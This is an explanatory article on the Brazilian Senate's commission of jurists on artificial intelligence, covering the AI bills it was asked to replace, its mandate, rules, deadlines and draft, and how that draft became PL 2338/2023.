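# The Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence (CJSUBIA): its creation, mandate and members

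## How Brazil's Congress replaces a bill, and the two Senate bills on AI

The Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence (CJSUBIA) was a temporary group of eighteen legal experts. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed them in February 2022 to draft one text on artificial intelligence (AI) that senators could adopt in place of three pending bills. All three bills consisted mostly of principles. The Senate had pulled one of them from a vote in May 2021 and had not brought it back.

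### Two houses and one text

Brazil's Congress has two houses, the Chamber of Deputies and the Federal Senate, and an ordinary bill must pass both. A bill, cited as PL (projeto de lei) with its number and year, starts in the house of the legislator who proposes it, called the originating house. The other is the revising house, and Article 65 of the Constitution gives it three options. It can approve the text unchanged, and the bill then goes to the president of the Republic, who signs it into law ("sanction") or vetoes it. It can reject the bill, which then fails. Or it can change the text, and the bill then returns to the originating house, which makes the final decision on the changes.

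The Senate was the originating house for the two senators' AI bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021, and the revising house for PL 21/2020, the bill of principles that the Chamber passed in September 2021. If the senators had approved the Chamber's text unchanged, it would have needed only the president's signature to become law. If they changed it, it had to go back to the Chamber.

Before a vote, one legislator, the rapporteur (relator), studies the bill and the amendments colleagues have filed, and writes a report recommending what to do with each. If smaller changes would not fix the bill, the rapporteur can propose a substitute (substitutivo), which replaces the entire text. A substitute is formally still an amendment, so the bill keeps its number even if none of the original text remains.

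The Senado Federal's *55ª Sessão Deliberativa Remota* (2021), the transcript of the Senate's sitting of 26 May 2021, has an example of each route. Senator Antonio Anastasia, as rapporteur, recommended approving a text on airline refunds exactly as the deputies had passed it the day before. The text had begun as a provisional measure, a presidential decree that Congress must confirm. The senators agreed, and Pacheco announced that it would go for sanction. Senator Romário handled a senator's bill extending a tax exemption on cars for taxi drivers and disabled people, which had fifteen amendments. He proposed a substitute that added deaf buyers, accepted one amendment in full, and rejected most of the others because they lacked cost estimates.

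If a house handled several bills on one subject separately, it could pass rules that contradict each other. Article 48 of the Senate's internal rules therefore lets its president order related bills to move together, and approval of one text then disposes of the others. The Senate disposed of these three bills in this way, archiving them on 10 December 2024 after approving a substitute to a later bill, PL 2338/2023, according to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), the official record of that bill.

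### PL 5051/2019: a human always decides

Senator Styvenson Valentim, of the Podemos party in Rio Grande do Norte, introduced the first of the three bills in September 2019. A month later he introduced another, for a national AI policy, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019). The Senate did not join this second bill to the others until August 2023, so it was not among the texts the commission set out to replace.

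PL 5051/2019 is very short. Valentim (2019), in *Bill of Law No. 5051 of 2019*, the English translation, needed only seven articles and less than two pages. Article 2 lists the foundations for using AI in Brazil:

- human dignity, freedom, democracy and equality
- human rights, plurality and diversity
- privacy and personal data
- transparency, reliability and the possibility of auditing systems
- human supervision

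Article 3 sets the aim of reconciling the value of human work with economic development. Article 5 gives guidelines to federal, state and municipal governments, including training for workers and the "gradual adoption" of AI. Article 6 directs public bodies to seek quality and efficiency when they use AI. The bill provides for no penalties and no enforcement authority.

Article 4 is different because it would have changed people's legal position. Under it, decision-making systems based on AI "will always be auxiliary to human decision-making." Its first paragraph requires the form of supervision to suit the type, seriousness and implications of the decision. Its second makes an AI system's supervisor civilly liable for damage from the system.

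The article's opening sentence covers only systems that make decisions, while its liability paragraph covers all AI systems. In the justification attached to the bill, Valentim described the broader version, in which every AI system has a human supervisor who is always liable. As written, the article might not require a supervisor for a translation program, yet still make a supervisor liable for it.

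Parentoni, Valentini and Alves (2020), three researchers from Minas Gerais, reviewed the bill article by article in *Panorama da regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. They approved of legislating by principle, since the technology changes fast, but concluded that the bill contained technical legal errors and didn't reflect how AI works in practice. They complained, for instance, that it never defined artificial intelligence. They found Article 4 the most open to criticism.

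Parentoni and colleagues' main objection was that Article 4 would make it unworkable in Brazil to use systems that decide by themselves, such as a self-driving car or an online bank's program that resets a customer's credit limit. They distinguished these from systems that only inform, such as a phone assistant that lists nearby restaurants, and systems that give advice, such as medical software that suggests treatments but leaves the decision to the doctor.

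The wording mostly supports them. The article's opening sentence, with its "always", leaves the decision itself to a human. They don't discuss the first paragraph, which lets supervision vary with the gravity of the decision. A defender of the bill could argue from it that a bank might only have to check a sample of credit limits each month, but that paragraph governs how a person supervises and doesn't change who makes the decision. At best, the article is unclear about something banks were already doing.

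The liability rule has a more serious problem because the bill doesn't define the "supervisor" it holds liable. The word appears only once in the bill's seven articles, in the sentence that imposes liability. Critics give examples that the bill doesn't resolve. They ask whether the supervisor of a voice assistant is the company that built it or the owner who trains it every day with personal preferences, and whether the answer changes when the owner sells the phone. They also ask who supervises a self-driving car with parts from many manufacturers and several passengers a day.

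Valentim's text also does not settle whether the supervisor would be liable without having done anything wrong. Parentoni and colleagues imagined a car that passes ten thousand hours of tests, then mistakes a windblown shopping bag for a child, swerves and causes an accident. It is unclear whether careful testing would be a defence under the text.

Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, gives people a right to request a review of decisions made by a machine alone. Legislators had dropped the requirement that a human do the review, so one program may check another. Article 4 of the bill would have left no such decisions to review. The critics are right that this is a contradiction, but calling it a legal error is a little strong, because Congress may change an earlier law with a later one, and Valentim may have wanted to. The weakness is that he didn't mention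 the LGPD in either the articles or the justification, so judges would have had to work out how the two fit together.

The clearest slip is a harmless redundancy in Article 7, which brings the law into force 45 days after publication. Brazilian law already applies that period when a statute doesn't specify one.

So the criticism holds on the points that matter most, the ban on machine decisions and the undefined supervisor. Parentoni and colleagues objected to having one rule for every use of AI, not to human control as such. For public tenders and contracts, they would keep the decision with an official and let AI only inform or advise.

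### PL 872/2021: human intervention when necessary

Eighteen months after Valentim's bill, Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, of the MDB party in Paraíba and then vice-president of the Senate, introduced another. Vital do Rêgo (2021), in *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021*, argued on more commercial grounds, citing a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. He wanted to bring the ethical frameworks that other countries were using into Brazilian law. He named the recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of ethical principles for AI.

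His bill has six articles. The foundations in Article 2 are close to Valentim's and include ethics, human rights, democratic values, diversity, privacy, transparency, reliability and security. They differ in the last item, which guarantees human intervention "whenever necessary". A bank's program could still set credit limits under that wording. The bill does not specify who decides whether intervention is necessary, or when they must decide.

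Article 4 looks stricter, since it lists seven things that AI solutions "must" do. Several would be hard to argue about in court. For example, AI must preserve the bonds of solidarity between peoples and generations, and must not restrict personal choices of lifestyle. Solidarity, autonomy and democratic participation are principles of the Montreal Declaration, written as an ethical guide, and the word "must" does not by itself make them legal duties.

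Other items are closer to something an engineer could build or an auditor could check: safety tools that let a person intervene, decisions that are traceable and free of discriminatory bias, and governance standards for managing risk continuously. The article still places these duties on "solutions" and names no developer, company or public agency that would have to carry them out.

The bill has no liability rule, no penalties, no supervising authority and no definition of AI. Vital do Rêgo thus avoided the worst problems of PL 5051/2019 largely by leaving out the rules that had caused them. But he kept one phrase that the critics had attacked, the guarantee of "gradual adoption" in the guidelines for governments. Parentoni and colleagues had warned that it would bar the rapid rollout of an experimental medical system even if that system was better at detecting COVID-19. That is a broad reading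 of a guideline, but nothing in either bill excludes it. Vital do Rêgo's other guidelines mostly promote AI through public and private investment, cooperation with industry, and tax incentives for companies that invest in research.

### How the Senate handled the bills in 2021

The Senate was voting remotely because of the pandemic, under rules that sent PL 872/2021 to the floor without a committee stage. On 25 May 2021 the bill went onto the next day's agenda, with Senator Eduardo Gomes, the government's leader in Congress, as rapporteur. The same day, Valentim, whose own bill was twenty months old, asked the Senate to consider the two bills together.

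By two o'clock the next afternoon, eight senators had filed seventeen amendments. When the sitting opened at four, Gomes asked Pacheco to take the bill off the agenda. He said he had still been receiving suggestions and word of similar bills the day before, and needed time to hear from outside organisations and talk to Vital do Rêgo. Pacheco agreed at once, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Senator Izalci Lucas said he had already prepared a request for a special debate, and the Senate approved one on 27 May.

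That debate took place on 16 July. Its transcript, the Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), shows that the discussion had already moved well beyond both bills. Senator Eduardo Girão, who was in the chair, said that the amendments considerably widened the original proposal. They dealt with preserving jobs, false news and hate speech, the inclusion of disabled people, traceability, civil liability and a more precise definition of AI. One, by Senator Jean Paul Prates, concerned risk assessment. Senator Esperidião Amin asked for the law to require its own periodic review. He also remarked that the session was opening the Senate's discussion of AI, at least in that legislature, which was then in its third year.

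The Senate had invited twelve speakers and gave them five minutes each. Five came from ministries or the data protection authority and four from technology business associations. The others included Dora Kaufman, an academic who studies the social effects of AI, and Fabrício da Mota Alves, whom Pacheco would appoint to the commission of jurists seven months later. Luis Felipe Salin Monteiro, the federal secretary for digital government, praised the bill's ethical principles but said it needed more discussion and warned against limits that would hold back the economy. Henrique de Oliveira Miguel, from the science ministry, was keener and told senators that regulation was necessary. PL 872/2021 did not return to the voting agenda that year.

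The Chamber moved faster, and its finished bill, PL 21/2020, reached the Senate on 30 September 2021. In October, Senator Rodrigo Cunha asked for the science committee to examine PL 872/2021 first, and in November he asked the same for PL 21/2020. Three days after his second request, the Parliamentary Front for Entrepreneurship, a cross-party business caucus, wrote to the Senate asking it to start work on PL 21/2020 and approve it. The Senate's record of that bill lists no procedural step until 3 February 2022, four months after it arrived.

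On that day the Senate's presidency published the Chamber's bill and joined it to PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. It cited the bills' related subject and Valentim's request from the previous May, although he had asked only for the two Senate bills to be joined and had written before the Chamber's text arrived. Gomes was still rapporteur of PL 872/2021, so he would have to combine the three texts into one. Pacheco created the commission of jurists later that month, through Act No. 4 of 2022, to help with the drafting.

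## PL 21/2020, the Chamber's bill of principles

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará in the PDT party, filed PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Luisa Canziani, a PTB deputy from Paraná and the Chamber's rapporteur, rewrote the bill before the Chamber passed it. The text that passed omitted most of the rights and duties in Bismarck's version.

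### From rights and duties to guidelines

The original bill had sixteen articles. CEST, a research centre at the University of São Paulo, reprinted it in *Relatório sobre Inteligência Artificial e o Projeto de Lei 21/20* (2022). Article 7 gave people affected by an AI system the right to know which institution was responsible for it. They could also ask about the criteria and procedures that had worked against them, and about the system's use of their sensitive data. Article 8 let them defend these rights in court, alone or as a group.

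Article 9 listed duties for the companies and public bodies that develop or operate AI. They had to assess a system's risks before launching it, and whoever set it up had to shut it down if humans could no longer control it. Public authorities could also ask them to publish an impact report. Even this version had no fines or supervising authority.

On 6 July 2021 the deputies voted on a request to treat the bill as urgent, which would let the full Chamber vote on it before the committees had finished with it. Digital Policy Alert lists that day as the bill's approval, but the Chamber's summary of the sitting, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 06/07/2021* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2021), shows that the vote was only about urgency. The summary still describes a bill on "principles, rights and duties".

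On 25 September, CEST and three partner groups held an international discussion of the bill, which more than 600 people watched. Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat who studies AI, thought many of the bill's principles were too open for it to count as regulation, but he liked its balance of rights and obligations. Three days later, Canziani presented a substitute that left out most of those rights and obligations.

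The deputies voted on it the next day. Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021) lists a request to take the bill off the agenda and another to postpone the discussion by one sitting. Leo de Brito, of the Workers' Party (PT), argued that the text needed adjustments, but his party then withdrew its delaying motions and supported the bill. The bill passed by 413 votes to 15, as the law firm TozziniFreire reported in *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

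PSOL, a small left-wing party, was the only party to vote against the bill, according to the congressional news site Congresso em Foco. Its deputy Talíria Petrone objected that there had been too little debate and too few public hearings. The deputies rejected two PT amendments. One would have required an impact study, open to the public, before anyone developed high-risk AI. The other would have given users a role in preventing discrimination by AI programs.

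### What the Chamber passed

The final text has ten articles and a new title, which replaces "rights and duties" with "foundations, principles and guidelines". The Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020) is an English translation of the text.

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that works towards goals set by humans, can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and produces predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article excludes automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn in this way. Bismarck's definition, which was close to the OECD's, did not require the ability to learn. A lender's program that rejects everyone below a fixed income could therefore fall under his definition but not Canziani's, though this isn't certain because her list of AI techniques includes logic-based systems, many of which don't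 learn either.

Article 4 lists fifteen foundations, including human rights, privacy, non-discrimination, free enterprise, national defence and the freedom of business models. Business models must not conflict with the bill, but this is a weak limit because the bill prohibits little. The article also encourages companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct and guides to good practice. Its last sentence allows these codes to serve as "indicative elements of compliance".

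Some of the eight principles in Article 5 are weaker than Bismarck's. One of his principles was that nobody could use AI for discriminatory, illegal or abusive purposes, while Canziani's text includes only "mitigation of the possibility" of such use. Her principle of neutrality is explicitly a recommendation that developers and operators try to find and reduce biases that break existing law. In *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), the internet research institute IRIS reasonably argued to the commission of jurists that these two principles had little legal force and set no consequences for a breach.

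Another of the eight principles, "data availability", would have had an immediate legal effect by creating an exception to copyright law. Developers could have trained AI on copyrighted texts and databases, provided this didn't affect the owner's normal use of the work.

The principle of transparency gives people a right to clear information in three cases:

- when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot
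- about who operates the system, whether a company or an individual
- about the general criteria that guide the system, if it could pose a relevant risk to fundamental rights

Trade and industrial secrets limit all three, and the article mentions them again in the item on criteria. A company could therefore disclose that its program considers income and payment history without disclosing how much weight it gives each.

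Article 6 sets out how public authorities should regulate AI. They should write specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law, and each regulator should keep to its own sector. Before adopting a rule, they must consult the public and analyse its likely impact. They must also weigh the risks of a system against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. This last comparison is sensible because, if a program misses fewer tumours than the method it replaces, its remaining errors are a poor reason to ban it. When an authority finds a high risk, the only specific power the article gives it is to request information about safety measures, within the limits of trade secrecy.

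The liability rule is also in Article 6. PL 5051/2019 would have made an undefined "supervisor" liable for damage. Under Canziani's text, liability rules should instead depend on fault, unless another law provides otherwise, and should consider how far each company took part. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects is not a consumer, so she would usually have to prove that the employer or the developer had been careless.

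Consumers would not have to prove fault, and public bodies and companies that provide public services would be liable for damage their agents cause. But the consumer exception would make companies liable only "within the limit of their effective participation". Under Brazil's Consumer Code, a victim can generally claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. A court could have read the bill's wording as requiring the victim to collect a share from each.

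### Supervision and penalties

The bill creates no new authority. Article 8 leaves supervision to existing regulators, such as the central bank for lenders, under rules that the federal government would issue later. The regulators would "establish rights, duties, and responsibilities", recognise self-regulatory bodies and monitor how companies manage risk. They could have added substance to the bill, but it allows specific rules only when absolutely necessary. Article 8 covers the guidelines in Articles 6 and 7 but not the principles in Article 5, so it gives no regulator the job of enforcing transparency or non-discrimination.

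None of the bill's ten articles contains a penalty. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2021) made this a central objection in a technical note. It argued that principles with little binding force are fragile when nobody can supervise companies or public bodies and compel them to comply.

The only new individual right is the right to information in Article 5. A judge could probably enforce it, since it is written as a right. But the bill sets no procedure for requesting information and no deadline for answering, and it no longer includes Bismarck's article on going to court.

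### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's program rejects a woman's loan application. The table compares what she could demand under the bill with what she could already demand under the LGPD and the Consumer Code.

| What she wants | PL 21/2020 | Existing law |
|---|---|---|
| To know that she is dealing with a machine | Yes, if she is communicating with it directly | No specific rule |
| To know who is responsible | Yes, the operator of the system | Yes, the company in charge of her data (LGPD) |
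| An explanation | General criteria, if there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights | Criteria and procedures behind an automated decision (LGPD) |
| A review of the decision | No | Yes, if a machine alone decided (LGPD) |
| Access to her data and correction of errors | No | Yes (LGPD and Consumer Code) |
| Compensation for damage without proving fault | Yes, under the Consumer Code | Yes, for a defective service (Consumer Code) |

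If the program refused her because the records still show a debt she has paid, existing law lets her see the record, have it corrected and ask for a new decision. Under the bill, she would have learned, at most, that the bank considers past debts.

The bank can invoke trade secrecy under either the LGPD or the bill. The LGPD, unlike the bill, allows the data protection authority to audit the program for discrimination if the bank withholds an explanation for that reason.

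The bill's rule on general criteria would have helped her in one situation that the LGPD covers poorly. If an employee looks at the program's score and then clicks "refuse", the bank can argue that a human decided and that Article 20 of the LGPD doesn't apply. The bill's rule doesn't depend on whether a human made the decision. She would still have had to show that the program met the definition of AI and that a refused loan posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights.

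The bill would have left the older rights in place, since Article 4 calls for harmony with both laws, but she would have gained very little. Bismarck's original would have given her more, because it promised information on criteria and procedures to anyone the system had adversely affected, without the test of risk to fundamental rights.

### The defence of a light law

Canziani told the deputies that she had taken the best of international experience, with risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. She said that failing to approve the bill that day would inhibit investment in Brazil. Business groups agreed. The *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), published by ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, backed her substitute and argued that the law had to remain principle-based to guarantee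 fundamental rights and allow innovation.

Bismarck defended the bill as a guest at the commission's opening meeting on 30 March 2022. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) includes the transcript. He said he and his colleagues had deliberately not tried to foresee everything involved in AI. They wanted a bill of principles with some parameters, and above all they wanted AI to help the country develop, through patents, university research and new wealth. He offered the commission the Chamber's reports on its debates and did not object to Canziani's changes.

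His point about foresight is a good one, since the European Union later had to add rules on general-purpose AI models that its 2021 draft lacked. But his point doesn't explain why the Chamber removed the duty to assess risks before launch or the article on going to court, because neither provision depends on predicting the technology.

Canziani's comparison with Europe is also weaker than it sounds. As Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the commission's chair, described it at the same meeting, the European draft identified in advance some activities risky enough to justify stricter regulation, such as subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability. PL 21/2020 adopts the idea that rules should be proportionate to risk, but it names no such activities and leaves regulators to decide case by case what is risky.

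### The charges against it

Paulo Rená, a researcher at IRIS, wrote in IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022) that the Chamber had voted with exaggerated haste. His criticism fits the text that passed, which was a day old, better than the bill as a whole, which had been in the Chamber for almost twenty months and had gone through public hearings. Cueva thought it was perhaps the most debated of the three bills, but much of that debate concerned a different text. The report CEST sent to the commission in May 2022, seven months after the vote, still reprinted Bismarck's original.

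Rená also called the bill a copy with "only a technological shell, but without legal content". He believed that someone had deliberately weakened the original wording to leave the market freer. A comparison of the two versions confirms that the wording was weakened. The bill's supporters openly wanted to attract investment and avoid detailed rules, but they did not accept that this meant neglecting rights.

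The bill had some legal content, so "without legal content" is an overstatement. It included the copyright exception and the fault rule, and Article 9 reserved legislation on AI to the federal government. At the CEST event, the lawyer Silvia Melchior had mentioned AI bills in Ceará, Paraíba and Minas Gerais, which Article 9 would have blocked. Most of the bill's legal content protected developers from copyright claims, liability without fault and differing state laws.

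On 30 March, commission member Filipe Medon warned his colleagues against a law that only repeated principles from international documents and offered no concrete measures against problems such as algorithmic discrimination. He was talking about the text the commission might write, but the warning closely fits PL 21/2020, whose clause on discrimination requires no testing and offers no remedy. Medon also opposed choosing a single liability regime in advance, whether based on fault or not. That objection fits the bill less well, because it makes fault the normal rule but has exceptions for consumers and public services.

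Another member, Clara Iglesias Keller, wanted rights and procedures that went beyond principles, including ways for people to contest the use of AI. She also asked for caution about self-regulation, criticising wording that she cited as Article 3 but that is in Article 4. She said that specialist literature advises against leaving companies to regulate themselves where fundamental rights are at stake, and that the existence of a code does not show that anyone complies with it. She was open to hybrid arrangements that varied by sector and degree of risk.

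The text supports her concern. A banking association could write a code, the regulator could recognise the association under Article 8, and the bank that refused the loan could then present the code as a sign of compliance. The codes must respect the principles in Article 5, and a judge could give them little weight, since the bill provides only that they "may" count. But the bill doesn't require anyone to check whether the bank follows the code.

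## The founding act: what the commission was asked to do and what came of it

Pacheco issued Act No. 4 on 17 February 2022, two weeks after the Senate had joined the three bills under one rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes.

The Act made the commission responsible for supporting (*subsidiar*) the preparation of a draft substitute to inform the senators' consideration of the three bills, according to its official summary (Senado Federal, 2022). The summary describes the bills as intended to set "principles, rules, guidelines and foundations" for developing and applying AI in Brazil.

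### An advisory task

The commission could only advise. Its members were not legislators, so they could not file a bill or an amendment, and no senator had to adopt what they wrote. Under the Senate's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas* of 30 March 2022, which contains the commission's rules and work plan, the jurists would vote on a report and hand it to Pacheco and Gomes. Gomes could then use all, part or none of it.

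Under the work plan, the commission's rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, would present a complete replacement text, and the commission would vote on it. This went further than the mandate to support the preparation of a draft, which, taken literally, could have meant sending Gomes a list of recommendations.

The jurists had 120 days from their first official meeting, or "installation". The Senate's office for special committees handled administration, and the Senate's Legislative Consultancy, a staff of specialist advisers, helped with legislative drafting. The commission also asked the consultancy to study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries, according to *Bill is presented to regulate Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, a page from the Brazilian teaching and research institute IDP.

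The commission's members were probably unpaid. Pacheco helped create two other commissions of jurists that month, one six days before this one and one six days after. Under the same clauses in both founding acts, members receive no pay for their work, which is classed as a relevant public service, and the Senate covers travel, accommodation and publications.

### The impeachment commission

In Act No. 3, which Senado Federal (2022) published on 11 February, Pacheco asked eleven other jurists to draft a new impeachment law. Ricardo Lewandowski, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the group. The existing law dates from 1950. According to the Act, the 1988 Constitution had kept only part of it in force, both federal impeachments since then had led to disputes about its validity and procedure, and scholars and courts had criticised it as a source of institutional instability.

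Those jurists had 180 days to write an *anteprojeto*, a draft that becomes a bill only if someone with the power to propose laws files it. The Act doesn't mention any pending bill. On 23 February, Pacheco and the president of the Supreme Court created another commission to write new drafts on administrative and tax procedure. Their joint act also allowed 180 days (Senado Federal, 2022). Only the AI commission had to work on bills already before the Senate, and it had two months less.

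### Pacheco's reasons and Cueva's reading

Pacheco had flu on 30 March, so Gomes read out his message at the first meeting, according to the Senado Federal transcript. Pacheco thought that AI mostly benefited society, but not always, and that after years of rapid growth it was time to regulate it. He listed some questions for Congress: how new technologies affect citizenship and democracy, who is legally responsible for what AI causes, and how the law can combat the discriminatory and racist potential of algorithms such as facial recognition. He expected the jurists' knowledge of Brazilian and foreign law to help legislators examine the bills more technically.

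In his message he explained why he wanted experts, but not why he called them in four and a half months after PL 21/2020 had arrived from the Chamber. Bruno Bioni, a member of the commission, came closer to explaining the timing. He credited Pacheco and Gomes with seeing that the subject was complex and that a commission could refresh the debate. In December he thanked them for letting the discussion move at a pace that suited its complexity. Bioni was praising the two senators, so this is weak evidence of what they intended. But it fits Gomes's earlier decision to take PL 872/2021 off the agenda because he needed time to consult.

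Cueva, the chair, told the members that their mission was to help draft the Senate's substitute and so continue the "laborious legislative process" that the Chamber had begun. He wanted to recover material from the Chamber's hearings. He also thought that Bismarck's bill and the others had already moved Brazil past the question of whether to regulate AI. In the transcript of 28 April (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022), he described the task as drafting a substitute for bills that the Chamber had approved, although it had approved only PL 21/2020.

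He was right about the procedure, since a Senate substitute would have been the next step for the Chamber's bill. His reading did not settle how much of the Chamber's text should be kept. When Mendes presented the finished draft in December, she called the Chamber's bill pioneering and said the commission had tried to build on it. The draft went much further than the bill, with penalties and a list of prohibited uses.

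### The rules of 30 March

The members discussed the rules by video at a preparatory meeting on 24 March and approved them without objection six days later. Under the rules, Cueva drew up the work plan, set the agendas, delegated tasks, named his own stand-in and had the final say on whom to invite to hearings. He also decided anything the rules didn't cover, unless it needed the commission's approval.

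The commission needed an absolute majority, ten of its eighteen members, to start a meeting. If too few came, it could meet on a second call with any number. Decisions required a simple majority of those present, nobody could vote by proxy, and Cueva broke ties. Six members could have approved a text at a meeting of ten, and fewer might have been enough on a second call.

Members in the minority had some protection. Anyone present could ask for a separate vote on a single article, or even one item in a list, but a majority had to agree to hold it. Members could also propose changes to the text, and Mendes could merge proposals on the same provision. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could have their dissent recorded in the minutes.

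The final vote didn't test these rules, because nobody objected to the report. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of the 1 December meeting, shows that Cueva asked for comments, waited, and then asked those in favour to stay as they were. Mendes said the text was unanimous and that she didn't think the members had imagined they could manage it.

Eighteen people with different backgrounds agreed unanimously, which counts in the draft's favour, but the public can't see much of how they reached agreement. Cueva said a few days later that the members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones. Mendes mentioned one big debate, over whether public bodies needed their own chapter. The commission settled on a single provision that gives them extra duties, such as consulting the public before using a high-risk system.

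### Three stages and four themes

The work plan had three stages. The commission would first collect views through public hearings and written contributions, then hold working meetings and an international seminar, and finally write the report and the draft. The plan divided the subject into four themes:

- **Concepts:** what counts as AI, what exactly the law should regulate, and whether the rules should be general or differ by sector
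- **Impacts:** economic benefits, copyright and data mining, discrimination, and risks, including those too serious to accept
- **Rights and duties:** transparency, explanation, review of decisions, human intervention, correction of bias, and trade secrets
- **Accountability:** civil liability, impact assessments, audits, supervision, and "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision

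This went well beyond the three bills, none of which banned a category of AI as too risky or created a regulator. The commission put both ideas up for discussion before it had heard any witnesses. The summary of Act No. 4 refers to rules as well as principles, and another list of values would not have answered Pacheco's own questions about liability and discrimination. Someone who preferred the Chamber's light approach would therefore have a weak case that the jurists were already stretching their mandate.

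### A deadline that doubled

Under the rules, the 120 days began on 30 March, and the commission's work was suspended during the parliamentary recess from 18 to 31 July. The period ended on 28 July if the recess counts, or on 11 August if those fourteen days are excluded. The calendar set the last meeting for 12 August, one day after the later of these dates.

The commission kept to its calendar up to the international seminar on 9 and 10 June. It had planned to discuss the report on 24 June and 8 July, but the Senate recorded no official meeting between 10 June and 20 October. Much of the work had moved to the commission's five thematic groups, created on 18 May, which proposed chapters of the draft.

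To get more time, the commission had to send Pacheco a request explaining why, at least fifteen days before the deadline. It obtained another 120 days on 14 July, according to Cueva's written closing speech, Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Senado Federal's *Pauta da 10ª Reunião* (2022), the agenda for 1 December, identifies the extension as Act No. 12 of 2022.

The 240 days ended on 25 November, or on 9 December if the recess is excluded. The jurists delivered their report on 6 December, so they were on time only if the recess didn't count. Excluding the recess, they took 237 days, which matches the "almost 240 days" that commission member Fabrício da Mota Alves mentioned at the last meeting.

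### The report and the draft

Cueva did not release the text after the vote on 1 December because small formal corrections remained and he wanted to give it to Pacheco first. Pacheco received it on 6 December, after a short final meeting. According to the minutes of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Alves said the report had more than 900 pages and Cueva said the draft law had just over forty articles. On 8 December the Senate sent the report for publication, ordered it attached to the three bills and recorded the commission's work as complete.

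The draft gives individuals rights, sorts AI systems by risk and sets governance duties for companies and public bodies. Whatever a system's level of risk, anyone affected by it would have the right to know they were dealing with AI, ask for an explanation, and contest results that significantly affected them. The draft would prohibit three uses as "excessive risk": subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety, the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability to the same end, and general social scoring by public authorities. It classifies other uses as high risk, including recruitment, credit assessment, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would have to document them, test their reliability and take measures against discriminatory bias. They would be liable for damage without proof of fault, each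 according to its part in the damage. For lower-risk systems, the law would presume the supplier or operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise. An authority chosen by the federal executive would supervise compliance, and violations would carry penalties.

The woman whose loan application a bank's program rejected would have gained much more from this draft than from PL 21/2020. Her right to an explanation would cover an AI system's recommendations as well as its decisions, so the bank could not avoid giving one by having an employee click "refuse". The bank would also have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, because the draft classifies credit assessment as high-risk.

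Juliano Maranhão, another member, explained that the commission's draft concentrated on the relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people AI affects, and left the environment, employment and public investment for later debates. His colleague Thiago Sombra called the draft a starting point and expected Congress to change it.

### Why the draft became PL 2338/2023

Attaching the report to the three bills did not change their text. Because the jurists could not file a bill, a senator had to take up their draft. Gomes could have presented it as his substitute, as planned in Act No. 4, but Pacheco instead filed a new bill under his own name, PL 2338/2023. The bill set out to protect fundamental rights and ensure "safe and reliable systems" (Pacheco, 2023, in *Brazil*, the English translation published on 3 May). It reflects the commission's views, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório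 da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion piece from later that year.

Under Senate procedure, the draft needed a sponsor but did not have to become a new bill. If the senators had adopted it as a substitute for PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have made the final decision. Because PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, the Chamber is the revising house, and any changes it makes must go back to the senators. The same would have been true of a substitute for either of the older Senate bills.

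On 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created a temporary committee of senators to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. Gomes was again the rapporteur. He noted in his report that all the AI bills were now being considered together. The committee had 120 days, according to an earlier document by Gomes, but was still getting extensions in November 2024.

Gomes eventually wrote a substitute for PL 2338/2023, not for the three older bills. The committee's record from Senado Federal shows that it recommended that the Senate declare those three bills moot, meaning that they no longer needed a decision. The jurists' work thus came to replace them through PL 2338/2023, which didn't exist when Pacheco appointed the jurists.

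Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that senators had proposed almost 200 amendments by the time the party groups reached an agreement. The committee then approved the text without a roll call, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. PL 21/2020 was archived the same day and never returned to the deputies.

### In the Chamber since 2024

On 4 April 2025, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ordered the creation of a special committee of 34 deputies for PL 2338/2023 (Congresso em Foco, 2025). In June 2026 he ruled out a vote that week because the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta also made progress on the bill conditional on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

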